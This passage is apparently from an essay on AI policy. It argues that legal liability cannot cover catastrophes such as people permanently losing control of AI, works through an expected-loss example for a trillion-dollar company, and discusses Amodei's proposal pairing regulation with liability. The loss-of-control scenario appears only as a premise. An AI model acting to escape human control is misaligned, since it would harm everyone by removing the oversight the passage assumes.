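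Liability works much better for ordinary accidents than for disasters. If people permanently lost control of AI, there might be no court left to award damages. Even if courts still worked, a company could lose no more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is $10 billion. In the one-developer formula, cutting the expected loss to a tenth lowers the best safety share from 11% to zero.

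Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and he and Mowshowitz agree that neither is enough alone. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that obeyed the new rules would still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. That liability would make it riskier to comply only on paper, because a lab that knew its safety case was unsound could pass the review and still lose in court.
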